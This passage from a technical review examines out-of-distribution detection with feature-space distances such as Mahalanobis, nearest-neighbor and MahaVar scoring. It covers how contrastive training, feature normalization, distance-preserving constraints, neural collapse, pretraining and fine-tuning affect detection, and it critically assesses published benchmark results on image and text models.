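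Contrastive training suits nearest-neighbor scoring because both compare normalized features by angle. It also makes each class compact. An ordinary classifier only has to put each class on the right side of its decision boundaries, so the class may still spread over a wide area.

SSD, the 2021 method of Sehwag and colleagues, showed that labels are not essential. Its basic version trains a network to place two altered copies of the same image close together in feature space and different images far apart, then scores inputs by Mahalanobis distance. Because the network must tell individual images apart, training favors features that keep details a classifier could drop, except those changed by alterations such as recoloring and cropping.

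CIDER, which Ming, Sun, Dia and Li presented in 2023, made the two aims explicit. It keeps a prototype direction $\mu_c$ for each class. One part of the loss pulls images toward the prototype of their class, and the other pushes the prototypes apart:

$$L_{\text{dis}} = \frac{1}{C} \sum_{i=1}^{C} \log\left(\frac{1}{C-1} \sum_{j \neq i} \exp(\mu_i^\top \mu_j / T)\right)$$

With enough feature dimensions, the best arrangement of $C$ class prototypes has a cosine of $-1/(C-1)$ between every two prototypes, which is an angle of about 96° for ten classes. CIDER then uses nearest-neighbor distances to detect outliers.

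The evidence for contrastive training varies by dataset. On ImageNet, it lowered the FPR95 of Sun and colleagues' nearest-neighbor detector by 16 points, but in the single-domain tests it made far-OOD detection worse for both distances. Supervised contrastive training, like ordinary training, can lose features that all the classes share, because it doesn't need them to pull each class together.

### Normalizing features during training

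A simpler change keeps the softmax loss but removes feature length from it. A cosine-based softmax normalizes both the features and the class weights, so the logits become

$$z_c = s \cos\theta_c$$

where $\theta_c$ is the angle between the features and the weight vector of class $c$. The network can now lower the loss only by turning the features toward the right class and away from the others, not by making them longer.

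The scale $s$ is necessary because cosines only range from −1 to 1. With ten classes spread as far apart as possible, an image whose feature vector points exactly in the direction of its class has a cosine of 1 with that class and −1/9 with each of the others. The confidence in its class is only 0.25 for $s = 1$, but 0.9999 for $s = 10$.

*T2FNorm* normalizes features during training but uses the unnormalized ones for detection. Training therefore can't reduce the loss by changing the features' length, but the detector can still use length as evidence.

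### Networks that preserve input distances

Another line of work tries to prevent feature collapse, in which clearly different inputs have nearly the same features. It requires the feature extractor $f$ to satisfy

$$K_L \lVert x - x' \rVert \leq \lVert f(x) - f(x') \rVert \leq K_U \lVert x - x' \rVert$$

for every pair of inputs. The lower bound keeps different inputs apart, and the upper bound prevents tiny changes to an input from moving its features far.

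DUQ (2020) encourages this by penalizing input gradients that are too small or too large, and scores inputs by their distance to class centers. SNGP (2020) uses spectral normalization, which takes less computation, and a Gaussian process as its final layer. *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues, 2021) keeps the spectral normalization but replaces the Gaussian process with one Gaussian per class, fitted after training. Its method, DDU, scores inputs by their density under the mixture of these Gaussians.

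Spectral normalization limits the largest singular value of a weight matrix, which is the most the matrix can stretch any vector. This alone gives no lower bound, because a layer could still map two inputs to the same point. The lower bound comes from residual connections, which add a block's input to its output:

$$r(x) = x + g(x)$$

If $g$ stretches distances by at most a factor $c < 1$, it can cancel only part of the difference between two inputs. The triangle inequality gives

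$$(1-c)\lVert x - x' \rVert \leq \lVert r(x) - r(x') \rVert \leq (1+c)\lVert x - x' \rVert$$

With $c = 0.5$, one block can shrink a distance by at most half. Over ten blocks, the bound guarantees only that a distance stays between 0.001 and 58 times its original value, which allows severe distortion. The bound also can't hold for a whole image classifier, because a continuous mapping from the 3,072 pixel values of a small color image to a few hundred features must give some different images the same features.

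Mukhoti and colleagues compared the methods on Wide ResNets trained on CIFAR-10, averaging 25 runs.

| Method (AUROC) | Constraint | SVHN | CIFAR-100 | TinyImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax entropy | none | 94.4% | 89.4% | 88.4% |
| DUQ | gradient penalty | 93.7% | 85.9% | 86.8% |
| SNGP | spectral normalization | 94.0% | 91.1% | 90.0% |
| DDU | spectral normalization | 97.9% | 91.3% | 91.1% |
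| Ensemble of five networks | none | 97.7% | 92.1% | 90.1% |

DDU did about as well as an ensemble with only one network. But comparing DDU with the softmax baseline doesn't show that the constraint caused the gain, because the two differ in both training and score. SNGP, which has the same kind of constraint, did no better than an unconstrained network on SVHN, so much of DDU's advantage there probably came from measuring density in feature space.

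### Does the constraint cause the gains?

Several papers from 2021 question the theory behind these methods. *Can convolutional ResNets approximately preserve input distances?* (2021) points out that most implementations let $c$ exceed 1 because this works better in practice, but the lower bound no longer holds when $c$ exceeds 1. The paper offers a weaker explanation. It proves that, under mild conditions, residual blocks preserve distances between blurred versions of their inputs. The blocks would then preserve differences in overall shape and color but might lose differences in fine detail.

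Batch normalization layers can also stretch distances, but SNGP constrains only the convolutions, not these layers. *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty* (2021) found stretching factors of up to about 12 in trained ResNets, with 95% of channels above 1. The paper extends the constraint to batch normalization, which restores the upper bound on stretching.

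Even a perfect guarantee would apply to an input distance that may not be meaningful. *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty* (2021) notes that the constraint depends on a fixed measure of this distance, which is hard to choose for high-dimensional data. For example, shifting a fine checkerboard by one pixel can produce a larger pixel distance than adding a small tumor to a scan, because the shift changes every pixel value and the tumor changes only a few.

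Later evidence suggests that retraining may be unnecessary. In *Probabilistic Skip Connections for Deterministic Uncertainty Quantification in Deep Neural Networks*, Jimenez and Katzfuss (2025) look for an earlier layer whose features have not collapsed. At each layer, they compute the within-class share of the variance and the accuracy of a nearest-mean classifier. Among layers where the share exceeds 0.2, they choose the one with the highest accuracy, reduce its dimension and fit a probabilistic model. They report results that match or exceed those of methods that require retraining. Using their method, VGG16, which has no residual connections, did as well as a ResNet-18 trained with spectral normalization. Good detection therefore does not require preserving distances through the entire network.

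### Neural collapse

Neural collapse, in which a network gives two photographs of dogs the same features, is often confused with feature collapse, in which it gives a dog and a house number the same features.

Papyan, Han and Donoho described neural collapse in 2020. It appears when training continues after the network already classifies nearly every training image correctly, and it has four parts:

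- The features of each class shrink toward the class mean.
- The class means move to equal distances from their common center and from each other, in the same arrangement that CIDER aims for.
- The final layer's weight vectors line up with the centered class means.
- The classifier's prediction becomes the class with the nearest mean.

Outliers stand out more when classes are tight, because tight classes leave more empty space. If a class has a standard deviation of 1 in some direction, an outlier 2 units from the mean along that direction looks fairly ordinary. If the standard deviation falls to 0.1 and the outlier doesn't move, it is 20 standard deviations away.

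The Mahalanobis distance can become unreliable because the features of training images may collapse more than those of new images. Suppose training features have a standard deviation of 0.001 in one direction, while new images from the same classes have 0.05. That direction adds an average of 2,500 to the squared distance of an ordinary new image. An outlier that is 1 unit off in another direction, where the training standard deviation is 0.1, gains only 100 from that deviation, so variation in the collapsed direction can hide it.

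Adding a constant to the covariance reduces the problem. With 0.001 added to each variance, the ordinary image's average contribution falls from 2,500 to about 2.5, while the outlier's falls only from 100 to about 91.

### Does collapse help or hurt detection?

Harun, Gallardo and Kanan (2025), in *Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning*, found that stronger collapse improves out-of-distribution detection. They trained networks on 100 ImageNet classes and added two layers with fixed weights to encourage collapse. A separate loss term kept the features entering those layers spread out. They measured FPR95 with the energy score on eight outlier sets. Their collapse measure compares the spread within classes to the spread between them, so a lower value means stronger collapse.

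| Network | Collapse measure, before the added layers | Collapse measure, after | FPR95, before | FPR95, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG17 | 2.18 | 0.39 | 87.6% | 65.1% |
| ResNet-18 | 1.76 | 0.34 | 86.2% | 69.7% |
| ViT-Tiny | 5.77 | 2.75 | 90.9% | 83.2% |

L2 normalization during training gave a similar result. On VGG17, it lowered the collapse measure from 0.58 to 0.39 and FPR95 from 68.9% to 65.1%.

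Other results in the paper fit less well. A VGG17 with one added layer instead of two had slightly stronger collapse (0.375) but an FPR95 of 87.4%. On ViT-Tiny, the full method had weaker collapse than an ordinary network but a better FPR95. The ordinary networks also had FPR95 values of 90% to 97%, about what random scores would give, so the large gains come partly from a very weak baseline. These results use the energy score, which is computed from the network's outputs, so they don't show how collapse affects feature distances.

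Two papers cite the same work by Haas, Yolland and Rabus for opposite conclusions. *NECO* (2023) reports that they found better detection in collapsed networks, while *Beyond the Class Subspace* cites the work as evidence that features close to collapse make outliers harder to separate. The title of the Haas paper links neural collapse and L2 normalization with improved detection, which favors *NECO*'s reading.

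Both effects are possible because neural collapse describes only where the network maps training images. Tighter classes make outliers easier to find if the network maps them between the classes, but remove any small remaining difference if it maps them onto the classes. A user can't predict from the degree of collapse which will happen.

### The spread of distances across classes

One recent detector uses the geometry of neural collapse directly. Kim and Yoon (2026), in *MahaVar*, observed that a familiar image tends to be close to one class mean and about equally far from all the others, while an outlier's distances differ less. They normalize the features, compute the squared Mahalanobis distance $D_c$ to every class, and subtract a multiple of its variance across classes from the usual score:

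$$S(x) = \min_c D_c(x) - \alpha\,\mathrm{Var}_c\left[D_c(x)\right]$$

Suppose there are ten classes, and a familiar input and an outlier are both at distance 100 from their nearest class. The familiar input is at distance 300 from every other class, and the outlier is at 200. The variances of their distances are 3,600 and 900. Subtracting $\alpha$ times the variance from the nearest distance, with $\alpha = 0.015$ as chosen for CIFAR-10, gives scores of 46 and 86.5. The detector therefore separates two inputs that the nearest distance alone could not.

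The theory assumes equally spaced class means and uses Euclidean distance. If the features are centered and have length one, the variance across classes is exactly

$$\mathrm{Var}_c\left[\lVert f - \mu_c \rVert^2\right] = \frac{4R^2\rho}{C-1}$$

where $R$ is the length of each class mean and $\rho$ is the share of the feature vector's squared length that lies in the class subspace. The variance is therefore close to the reverse of ViM's residual, which measures what lies outside a main subspace. Kim and Yoon found a higher average $\rho$ for familiar images than for outliers in all 22 combinations of network and dataset with at least as many features as classes.

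Their guarantee for individual inputs is much weaker. It requires an outlier's inner product with every class mean to be below a threshold of at most $1/\sqrt{C-1}$, which is about 0.03 for ImageNet's 1,000 classes. Even a random direction in a 2,048-dimensional feature space would usually have a larger product with at least one class mean.

The experiments compare MahaVar with Mahalanobis++, the same distance without the variance term.

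| Network and training set | AUROC, Mahalanobis++ | AUROC, MahaVar | FPR95, Mahalanobis++ | FPR95, MahaVar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ImageNet-1K | 87.05% | 88.24% | 45.1% | 41.3% |
| Swin-B, ImageNet-1K | 88.29% | 89.49% | 48.3% | 44.5% |
| ViT-B, ImageNet-1K | 87.90% | 88.20% | 48.9% | 48.5% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 90.80% | 91.12% | 49.6% | 45.6% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 82.75% | 83.80% | 70.3% | 68.0% |

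The gains are small but consistent. ViT-B gained least, as the theory would suggest, since its 768 features are too few for 1,000 equally spaced class means. With only three ImageNet networks, this could also be chance. Variance alone had an AUROC of 59.9% on ImageNet, so it is useful only as a correction to the distance.

Kim and Yoon chose $\alpha$ on validation outliers from OpenImages-O for ImageNet and from TinyImageNet for CIFAR, and both sources also appear in the tests. This overlap probably doesn't explain the whole gain, because average FPR95 also fell on iNaturalist, which they did not use for tuning, from 22.2% to 16.1%, though it rose slightly on Textures. On ResNet-50, a version that uses a ratio and needs no $\alpha$ did even better, with 40.0% FPR95.

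Kim and Yoon add 0.001 to every variance in the covariance estimate. The variances of normalized features sum to at most 1, so with 2,048 features they average less than 0.0005. The added constant is therefore larger than the typical variance, which makes the distance much closer to Euclidean. Consistent with this, replacing Mahalanobis with Euclidean distance in MahaVar lowered its average ImageNet AUROC only from 88.64% to 88.02%. The experiments support using the spread of distances across classes, but they provide little evidence about how collapse affects a Mahalanobis distance that weights directions fully by their variance.

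### A test of center loss

Center loss makes classes tighter on purpose by adding a penalty on each image's squared distance from its class center:

$$L = L_{\text{softmax}} + \frac{\alpha}{2} \lVert f(x) - c_y \rVert^2$$

*Don't Collapse Your Features* (Ray, 2026) trains a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with and without this penalty. The detector computes a Mahalanobis distance on normalized features from an early and a late stage. A small network combines this distance with the largest cosine similarity to a class mean and the entropy of the softmax probabilities. Ray trained that network on noise and 5,000 SVHN images, then tested the detector on other SVHN images, 50 CIFAR-100 classes and noise.

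| Training | Accuracy | AUROC, SVHN | AUROC, CIFAR-100 | AUROC, noise | Average AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With center loss | 93.40% | 91.63% | 89.55% | 99.80% | 93.66% |
| Without center loss | 93.11% | 93.72% | 90.79% | 100.00% | 94.83% |

Ray concludes that center loss significantly degrades detection, but the 1.17-point difference comes from one random seed. Over five seeds, the version with center loss alone ranged from 92.09% to 94.48%, a spread about twice that difference, with a standard deviation of 0.85 points. Ray did not repeat the version without center loss.

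Ray suggests that overly tight classes make the covariance matrix unstable, but does not report the matrix's stability with and without the penalty, so this explanation is also untested. The final score also depends on two other signals and on training with real outliers, so a change in AUROC may not come from the distance. A convincing test would compare the Mahalanobis distance alone, with and without center loss, over several seeds and penalty strengths.

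## How much do pretraining and fine-tuning matter?

Features that suit a distance detector can come from changing the loss or from starting with a network pretrained on a larger and more varied dataset. Fine-tuning then continues training on the in-distribution classes, usually adjusting every weight. Linear probing takes less compute because it trains only a new final layer and leaves the features frozen.

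### The jump of 2021

Fort and colleagues took networks pretrained on ImageNet-21K, fine-tuned them on CIFAR-100 and used the ordinary Mahalanobis distance to detect CIFAR-10 images. The best earlier AUROC on this task was about 85%.

| Network | Accuracy on CIFAR-100 | AUROC, Mahalanobis | AUROC, softmax |
|---|---|---|---|
| BiT, ResNet-50 | 87.01% | 81.71% | 81.15% |
| BiT, wide ResNet-101 | 91.55% | 90.10% | 83.69% |
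| MLP-Mixer | 90.40% | 95.31% | 90.22% |
| ViT-B/16 | 90.95% | 95.53% | 91.89% |
| ViT-B/16 on top of a ResNet-50 | 91.71% | 96.23% | 92.08% |

Pretraining on a large dataset was not enough by itself. The BiT ResNet-50 was pretrained on the same data as the other models but fell short of the earlier record. The wide ResNet-101 was slightly better than ViT-B/16 at classification but much worse at detecting outliers. MLP-Mixer, which has no attention layers, did almost as well as ViT-B/16, so transformers are not essential.

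Pretraining with labels seems to help. A ViT pretrained without labels reached 88.78%, while one pretrained with labels reached 93.05%. Fort and colleagues stopped fine-tuning the second model early so that its accuracy would match the first model's.

Wang and colleagues pointed out that this evidence covered only the CIFAR sets and two detectors. In their tests on ImageNet-1K, a ViT pretrained on ImageNet-21K beat BiT on most outlier sets but did worse on Textures. They suspect that the ViT responds strongly to local patches, so a texture with familiar patches can go undetected even if it shows no whole object.

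### Outliers in the pretraining data

ImageNet-21K contains many animals and vehicles, so the pretraining images almost certainly included most of CIFAR-10's ten classes. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* objects that the test then measures how much the network remembers from pretraining. Fort and colleagues did not repeat the experiment with those classes removed from the pretraining data.

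A horse is still an outlier for a CIFAR-100 classifier even if the network learned about horses in pretraining, so 96% is a valid score on the benchmark. But the score measures how well the network separates kinds of object that it has probably already learned. It doesn't show that the network would detect something absent from its pretraining data.

However, exposure to the outlier classes is not enough for good detection. When Fort and colleagues gave CLIP, which was trained on 400 million image-text pairs, only the names of the CIFAR-100 classes, it separated CIFAR-100 from CIFAR-10 with an AUROC of just 69.49%. Adding the names of the ten outlier classes raised this to 94.68%. CLIP had evidently learned about those objects, but this knowledge did little to help detection until the researchers named the outliers.

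Other tests bear on the objection, though none settles it:

- The survey trained on six digit classes from SVHN or MNIST and used the other four as outliers. A ViT pretrained on ImageNet-21K's close relative ImageNet-22K did worse than methods trained from scratch. This fits the objection, but digits also differ so much from photographs that the pretrained features may simply suit them badly.
- In Fort and colleagues' genomics test, the outliers were bacteria discovered after 2016, and pretraining used only the known classes and unlabeled validation sequences. The Mahalanobis AUROC rose from 64.75% to 77.49%, so pretraining can help without including the test outliers. Part of the gain may come from replacing a convolutional network with a transformer.
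- Janiak and colleagues tested a ViT-B/16 with and without ImageNet-21K pretraining. Pretraining lowered FPR95 from 55.7% to 40.5% on NINCO but only from 84.3% to 75.9% on SSB-hard, all of whose classes come from ImageNet-21K. If memory were the whole explanation, one would expect SSB-hard to gain more, although its many mislabeled images limit how far its FPR95 can fall.

*One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) avoids the problem by using only networks trained on ImageNet-1K. It compares 56 ResNet-50s with four ViT-B/16s, averaging AUROC over 21 detectors and eight outlier sets. The ViTs classified better but were no better at detecting outliers. Four ViTs is a small sample, but the result suggests that much of the advantage of vision transformers in earlier tests came from their extra data.

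### Equal accuracy, different detectors

Vision transformers with the same architecture and pretraining data can still differ widely in how well they detect out-of-distribution (OOD) images. Müller and Hein (2024), in *How to train your ViT for OOD detection*, tested 296 vision transformers. Of these, 222 were pretrained on ImageNet-1K or ImageNet-21K with many different recipes and then fine-tuned on ImageNet-1K, and the rest started from CLIP. The OOD test images came from NINCO and 17 sets of simple synthetic images.

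The Mahalanobis detector did best with ImageNet-21K pretraining, where the best networks had an FPR95 below 30% on NINCO. Whether those networks also rejected the synthetic images depended largely on the weight decay in pretraining, which shrinks all the weights slightly at every step, and the learning rate in fine-tuning, which sets the size of the steps. The table gives the range of results over the 54 fine-tuned ViT-B/16 networks in this group, which also differed in augmentation and dropout.

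| Weight decay | Learning rate | Accuracy | FPR95, NINCO | FPR95, synthetic images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 80.3–84.5% | 28.5–41.9% | 0.0–1.0% |
| 0.1 | 0.03 | 78.6–83.9% | 30.9–47.2% | 27.5–83.1% |
| 0.03 | 0.01 | 79.4–84.3% | 29.6–51.1% | 0.0–57.0% |
| 0.03 | 0.03 | 78.1–84.5% | 31.6–52.3% | 32.1–77.7% |

The accuracy ranges are nearly the same in all four rows, but the last column runs from 0.0% to 83.1%. For example, two networks fine-tuned from the same pretrained weights had accuracies of 84.5% and 83.9%. The distance detector accepted none of the synthetic images with the first network, which had the lower learning rate, and 48.1% with the second. Maximum logit accepted at most 2.3% with any of the 54 networks, so the failure was specific to the distance.

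Müller and Hein suggest, but did not test, that stronger weight decay gives the feature space a helpful structure and that a low learning rate preserves it. Feature length may be part of the mechanism, since they later traced failures on the same synthetic images to short feature vectors.

They recommend pretraining on ImageNet-21K with the larger weight decay, choosing the pretrained network with the best validation accuracy, and fine-tuning it with the lower learning rate. Among networks trained this way, higher pretraining accuracy went with lower FPR95 on NINCO (rank correlation −0.72). However, they found the recipe using results on the test outliers, so it needs confirmation on other outliers.

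The recipe also doesn't carry over to CLIP-based networks, where feature distances often had an FPR95 above 90% and did no better than output-based scores. Müller and Hein suggest that CLIP's training on cosine similarity gives the features a different structure. A year later, L2 normalization produced a large gain on another CLIP-based network, which supports this explanation because L2 normalization and cosine similarity both ignore the length of the feature vector.

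### Two properties of the training features

A training recipe does not help someone who downloads an already trained network. Janiak and colleagues looked for properties of the training features that predict how well a Mahalanobis detector will work, and combined two of them.

The first is local intrinsic dimension, the number of directions the data use near a point. If the data near $z$ spread evenly over $m$ directions, the number of neighbors within a radius $r$ grows as $r^m$. On a line, the 25th of 50 neighbors is about half as far away as the 50th. With ten directions, it is about 93% as far away. The estimate uses this pattern:

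$$\frac{1}{m(z)} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} \left(\log r_k - \log r_j\right)$$

Here $r_j$ is the distance from $z$ to its $j$-th nearest neighbor. Janiak and colleagues set $k = 50$ and average the result over in-distribution images.

The second property is the slope of the within-class spectrum. They sort the eigenvalues of the tied covariance from largest to smallest and fit a straight line to their logarithms:

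$$\log \lambda_i \approx a + s\,i$$

With 768 features and $s = -0.01$, each variance is about 1% smaller than the one before, and the last is about 1/2,100 of the first. A steeper slope means more of the variation within classes lies in a few directions.

Across their networks, the product $m|s|$ tracked FPR95 for the plain, marginal and relative distances, and detection was better when the product was lower. They attribute this to the two properties compensating for each other. If the data vary along few local directions, the classes must be tight for outliers to stand out, but if the data vary along many, looser classes are enough. This may explain why neither property is enough on its own, but it doesn't explain why a lower product should be better, since they also interpret a steeper slope as a sign of tighter classes.

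When they use the product to choose the strength of normalization for a single network, their rule usually picks the setting with the highest product, so the product is not something to minimize. They note that a correlation across networks need not hold within one.

The correlation also covers only about 20 transformers, several from the same model family. Network size could explain part of the correlation. If the largest variance is 1,000 times the smallest, $|s|$ is about 0.018 with 384 features but 0.007 with 1,024. Larger networks may therefore have smaller slopes just because they have more features, and they often detect outliers better for other reasons.

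Accuracy is a poor guide to detection performance in the same set of networks. Six of them had ImageNet accuracies between 85.0% and 86.1%, but their average FPR95 with the plain distance ranged from 29.7% to 43.6%. BEiTv2 fine-tuned on ImageNet-1K had an accuracy of 85.5% and an FPR95 of 40.2%, while a CLIP-based ViT-B/16 with additional pretraining had an accuracy of 85.4% and an FPR95 of 33.5%.

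### Splitting the variance of the score

Janiak and colleagues also offer a partial mechanism. Let $\delta = f - \mu_c$ be an input's deviation from its nearest class mean. The squared Mahalanobis distance is the squared length of the deviation multiplied by a factor $W$ that depends only on its direction:

$$S = \lVert \delta \rVert^2\, W, \qquad W = \sum_{i=1}^{d} \frac{p_i}{\lambda_i}$$

where $p_i$ is the share of $\lVert \delta \rVert^2$ that lies along eigenvector $i$. In the earlier example with variances of 4 and 0.25, $W$ is 0.25 for a deviation along the first direction and 4 for one along the second.

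Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so the variance of the log score over familiar inputs splits exactly into three parts:

$$\mathrm{Var}[\log S] = \mathrm{Var}[\log \lVert \delta \rVert^2] + \mathrm{Var}[\log W] + 2\,\mathrm{Cov}[\log \lVert \delta \rVert^2, \log W]$$

The threshold has to lie above 95% of the familiar scores, so the more those scores vary, the more outliers can fall below it. The covariance was usually negative, meaning that longer deviations tended to point in directions with less weight, which keeps the scores closer together.

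In the decomposition, a steep spectrum makes the weights $1/\lambda_i$ very unequal, so $W$ varies more if inputs deviate in different directions. Experiments confirmed this effect. Rotating the deviations changed the variance of $W$ but not the variance of their lengths, and giving every input the same shares $p_i$ eliminated the variance of $W$.

The link from there to the two geometric properties is weaker. For each network, Janiak and colleagues fitted a formula that uses local dimension, slope and the curvature of the spectrum to predict how normalization changes the variance of the log score. The rank correlation varied greatly between networks, with a median of about 0.54. The decomposition also covers only familiar inputs. Two networks whose scores on familiar inputs are equally stable can still map outliers to different places, and no measurement on the training data can reveal that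 difference.

### Larger frozen networks

If pretraining is good enough, fine-tuning and class labels may be unnecessary. *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning* (Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil, 2026) tested this on frozen features from DINOv3, a family of vision models trained without labels, and Qwen3, a family of language models. It compared two detectors that use no class labels.

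The global detector is the marginal Mahalanobis distance. The local one, ReSCOPED, trains a small diffusion model on the features. From noisy copies of them, the model learns $s(z)$, the gradient of the log density. ReSCOPED then computes

$$T(z) = \frac{\lVert s(z) \rVert^2}{-\mathrm{tr}(\nabla s(z))}$$

and rejects inputs whose $T$ is rare among the training features. For a standard Gaussian with $d$ features, $T$ is $\lVert z \rVert^2/d$, which is close to 1 for typical inputs and 0 at the center. ReSCOPED can therefore reject a point that is unusually close to the center, which the Mahalanobis distance would rank as the most familiar of all.

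The table gives AUROC. For CIFAR-10, the outliers are CIFAR-100 images. For ImageNet-200, a 200-class subset of ImageNet-1K, the AUROC is averaged over two outlier datasets, SSB-hard and NINCO.

| Frozen DINOv3 | CIFAR-10, global | CIFAR-10, local | ImageNet-200, global | ImageNet-200, local |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 86.4% | 86.4% | 70.7% | 61.4% |
| Base | 92.3% | 91.9% | 79.7% | 83.4% |
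| Large | 97.0% | 96.9% | 88.7% | 88.2% |

On ImageNet-200, the difference between the detectors shrank from 9.3 points to 3.7 and then 0.5, with the local detector ahead on the middle network. AUROC scores there were well below the maximum, so a ceiling effect can't explain the shrinking difference. The difference also shrank on text. With short movie reviews as in-distribution data and other text collections as outliers, the global detector led by 17.5 points on the smallest Qwen3 model and by 0.2 on the largest.

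With CIFAR-10 as the training set and SVHN as outliers, the global distance's AUROC fell slightly as network size increased, from 99.7% to 98.3%. The evidence for convergence is also limited to three sizes from each of two model families.

Barkley and colleagues did not fit a class-wise distance to the same features, so their study does not test whether class labels would help. They instead compare their results with published ones. On CIFAR-100 with CIFAR-10 as outliers, ReSCOPED on the large frozen DINOv3 reached 94.3%, close to the 95.5% to 96.2% that Fort and colleagues got from fine-tuned ViTs with class-wise distances. But on the chatbot requests of CLINC150, the label-free distance reached only 90.3% with the largest Qwen3 model. A much smaller BERT, fine-tuned and scored with class-wise distances, had reached 97.92% on CLINC in the 2021 tests of the relative distance. The protocols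 may differ, but this gap is a reason to doubt that label-free distances on frozen features match class-wise ones in general.

### Frozen and fine-tuned text encoders

The benefits and drawbacks of fine-tuning are clearest in text encoders. *Is Fine-tuning Needed?* (Uppaal, Hu and Li, 2023) compared RoBERTa's features before and after fine-tuning it to classify newsgroup posts, film reviews or news items. These are the results for the Mahalanobis distance with the usual classification loss.

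| In-distribution data (outliers) | AUROC, frozen | AUROC, fine-tuned | FPR95, frozen | FPR95, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newsgroup posts (sentence pairs from RTE) | 100.0% | 94.5% | 0.0% | 28.5% |
| Newsgroup posts (IMDB film reviews) | 99.0% | 96.1% | 1.2% | 20.6% |
| IMDB film reviews (shorter reviews from SST-2) | 99.6% | 89.3% | 0.4% | 61.8% |
| News items (held-out news categories) | 55.0% | 87.7% | 93.9% | 46.7% |

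Detection with frozen features was nearly perfect when the outliers came from another collection of texts, but close to chance when they were new categories from the same collection. The nearest-neighbor detector showed a weaker version of the same pattern, with AUROC rising from 81.6% to 92.5% on the news categories.

The angles between features explain the reversal. In the frozen encoder, the means of the newsgroup classes were only 1.5° apart on average, so the whole collection formed one tight cluster that excluded other kinds of text. After one epoch of fine-tuning, the means were 91° apart, and the spread within classes had grown from 4.3° to 19.6°. This made the classes easy to tell apart, but other kinds of text could fall in the space between them.

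Detection worsened as fine-tuning continued. In a variant with extra pretraining on the newsgroup posts, AUROC on the RTE sentences was 95.5% after one epoch and 91.9% after ten. Uppaal and colleagues therefore recommend stopping early.

SST-2, in the third row of the table, contains film reviews with the same two classes as IMDB, positive and negative. These reviews are therefore not outliers under the OpenOOD definition, and a classifier that handles them correctly should perhaps accept them. The apparent decline in detection after fine-tuning may reflect better generalization.

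### When fine-tuning sharpens distances

Fine-tuning separates outliers more clearly from the training data when they differ in the same kinds of features that separate the training classes. Examples include new news categories, and CIFAR-10 objects for a CIFAR-100 classifier. In the tests that introduced the relative Mahalanobis distance, fine-tuning a ViT raised the plain Mahalanobis distance's AUROC on the CIFAR pair from 67.19% to 94.42%. Fine-tuning removes the separation when outliers differ in something that all the training classes share, such as the source or style of a text, because keeping that information does not reduce the classification loss.

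Some of the gain from fine-tuning comes from removing noise rather than learning about outliers. Janiak and colleagues tested a ViT-B/16 pretrained on ImageNet-21K before and after fine-tuning on ImageNet-1K. The plain distance's average FPR95 improved from 53.2% to 35.7%, but the relative distance, which already removes shared noise, improved only from 39.8% to 37.6%. For EVA02, another transformer, fine-tuning improved the plain distance from 56.5% to 40.8% but worsened the relative distance from 36.7% to 40.3%.

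The learning rate used for fine-tuning also matters. In Müller and Hein's 2024 study, fine-tuning improved detection on NINCO for every network pretrained on ImageNet-21K. On the synthetic images, the pretrained features did badly, with an FPR95 between 46.3% and 99.9%. Fine-tuning at the lower learning rate often fixed this, but at the higher rate it sometimes made detection even worse. The synthetic images differ from photographs in ways that have little to do with class, so the distinction between class features and shared features doesn't explain every case.

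Linear probing leaves the features unchanged, and therefore every distance computed from them, but it is less accurate than full fine-tuning. Probing RoBERTa for 100 epochs gave 61% accuracy on its best variant, compared with 86% after ten epochs of full fine-tuning. The gap should be smaller for encoders whose frozen features already separate the classes. DINOv2, for example, reached 83.0% accuracy on ImageNet in Janiak and colleagues' tests without being fine-tuned on it. Where accuracy requires fine-tuning and outliers may come from an entirely different source, one can keep the original encoder alongside the fine-tuned one and compute a distance from each, which requires a second forward pass.

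## When do feature distances beat output confidence, and when do they fail?

Computing both kinds of score on the same networks gives the fairest comparison, because the training data and features are then identical. Müller and Hein did this for their 44 ImageNet classifiers.

### Forty-four ImageNet classifiers

The table shows FPR95 averaged over the networks and the five usual outlier sets. GEN is an output-based score that applies a generalized entropy to the softmax probabilities.

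| Score | Uses | Average FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
| Energy | output | 53.0% |
| Softmax confidence | output | 52.7% |
| Maximum logit | output | 49.0% |
| GEN | output | 43.6% |
| Nearest neighbors | features | 48.9% |
| Mahalanobis | features | 42.5% |
| ViM | both | 41.9% |
| Mahalanobis, normalized features | features | 34.9% |

Feature distances do better on average, but without normalization their lead is unreliable. GEN's average is within about a point of the plain Mahalanobis distance's, and GEN does better on 20 of the 44 networks. At least one of the three simpler output-based scores beats the Mahalanobis distance on 13 networks, though by less than one point on five of them. Eleven of the 13 were pretrained on more data than ImageNet-1K, including both SwinV2 networks pretrained on ImageNet-21K and all three networks based on CLIP. On the larger SwinV2, maximum logit had an FPR95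 of 34.5%, compared with 41.8% for the Mahalanobis distance. The Mahalanobis distance compared worst on the contrastively trained ResNet-50, where its FPR95 was about twice that of energy.

Normalizing feature length removes nearly all of these losses. The normalized distance beats softmax confidence, energy and maximum logit on all 44 networks. GEN still beats it by 0.7 points on one network, a DeiT3-B/16 trained only on ImageNet-1K. On the contrastive ResNet-50, energy also beats it if ReAct or ASH-S reshapes the activations first.

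A network's average can conceal opposite results on different outliers. These are the FPR95 values for SwinV2-B, pretrained on ImageNet-21K.

| Outlier set | Energy | Mahalanobis | Mahalanobis, normalized |
|---|---|---|---|
| NINCO (near) | 38.3% | 58.2% | 31.3% |
| SSB-hard (near) | 47.8% | 81.4% | 62.0% |
| Textures (far) | 50.9% | 41.5% | 28.7% |
| OpenImages-O (far) | 26.3% | 23.2% | 9.7% |
| iNaturalist (far) | 13.9% | 3.5% | 1.6% |

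Even the plain distance beats energy on all three far-OOD sets, and its poor average comes entirely from the near-OOD sets. On SSB-hard, energy beats the normalized distance by 14 points. About 42% of the images in that set actually show an ImageNet class, so a detector that judged every image correctly would still have an FPR95 of about 40%, not far below energy's 47.8%.

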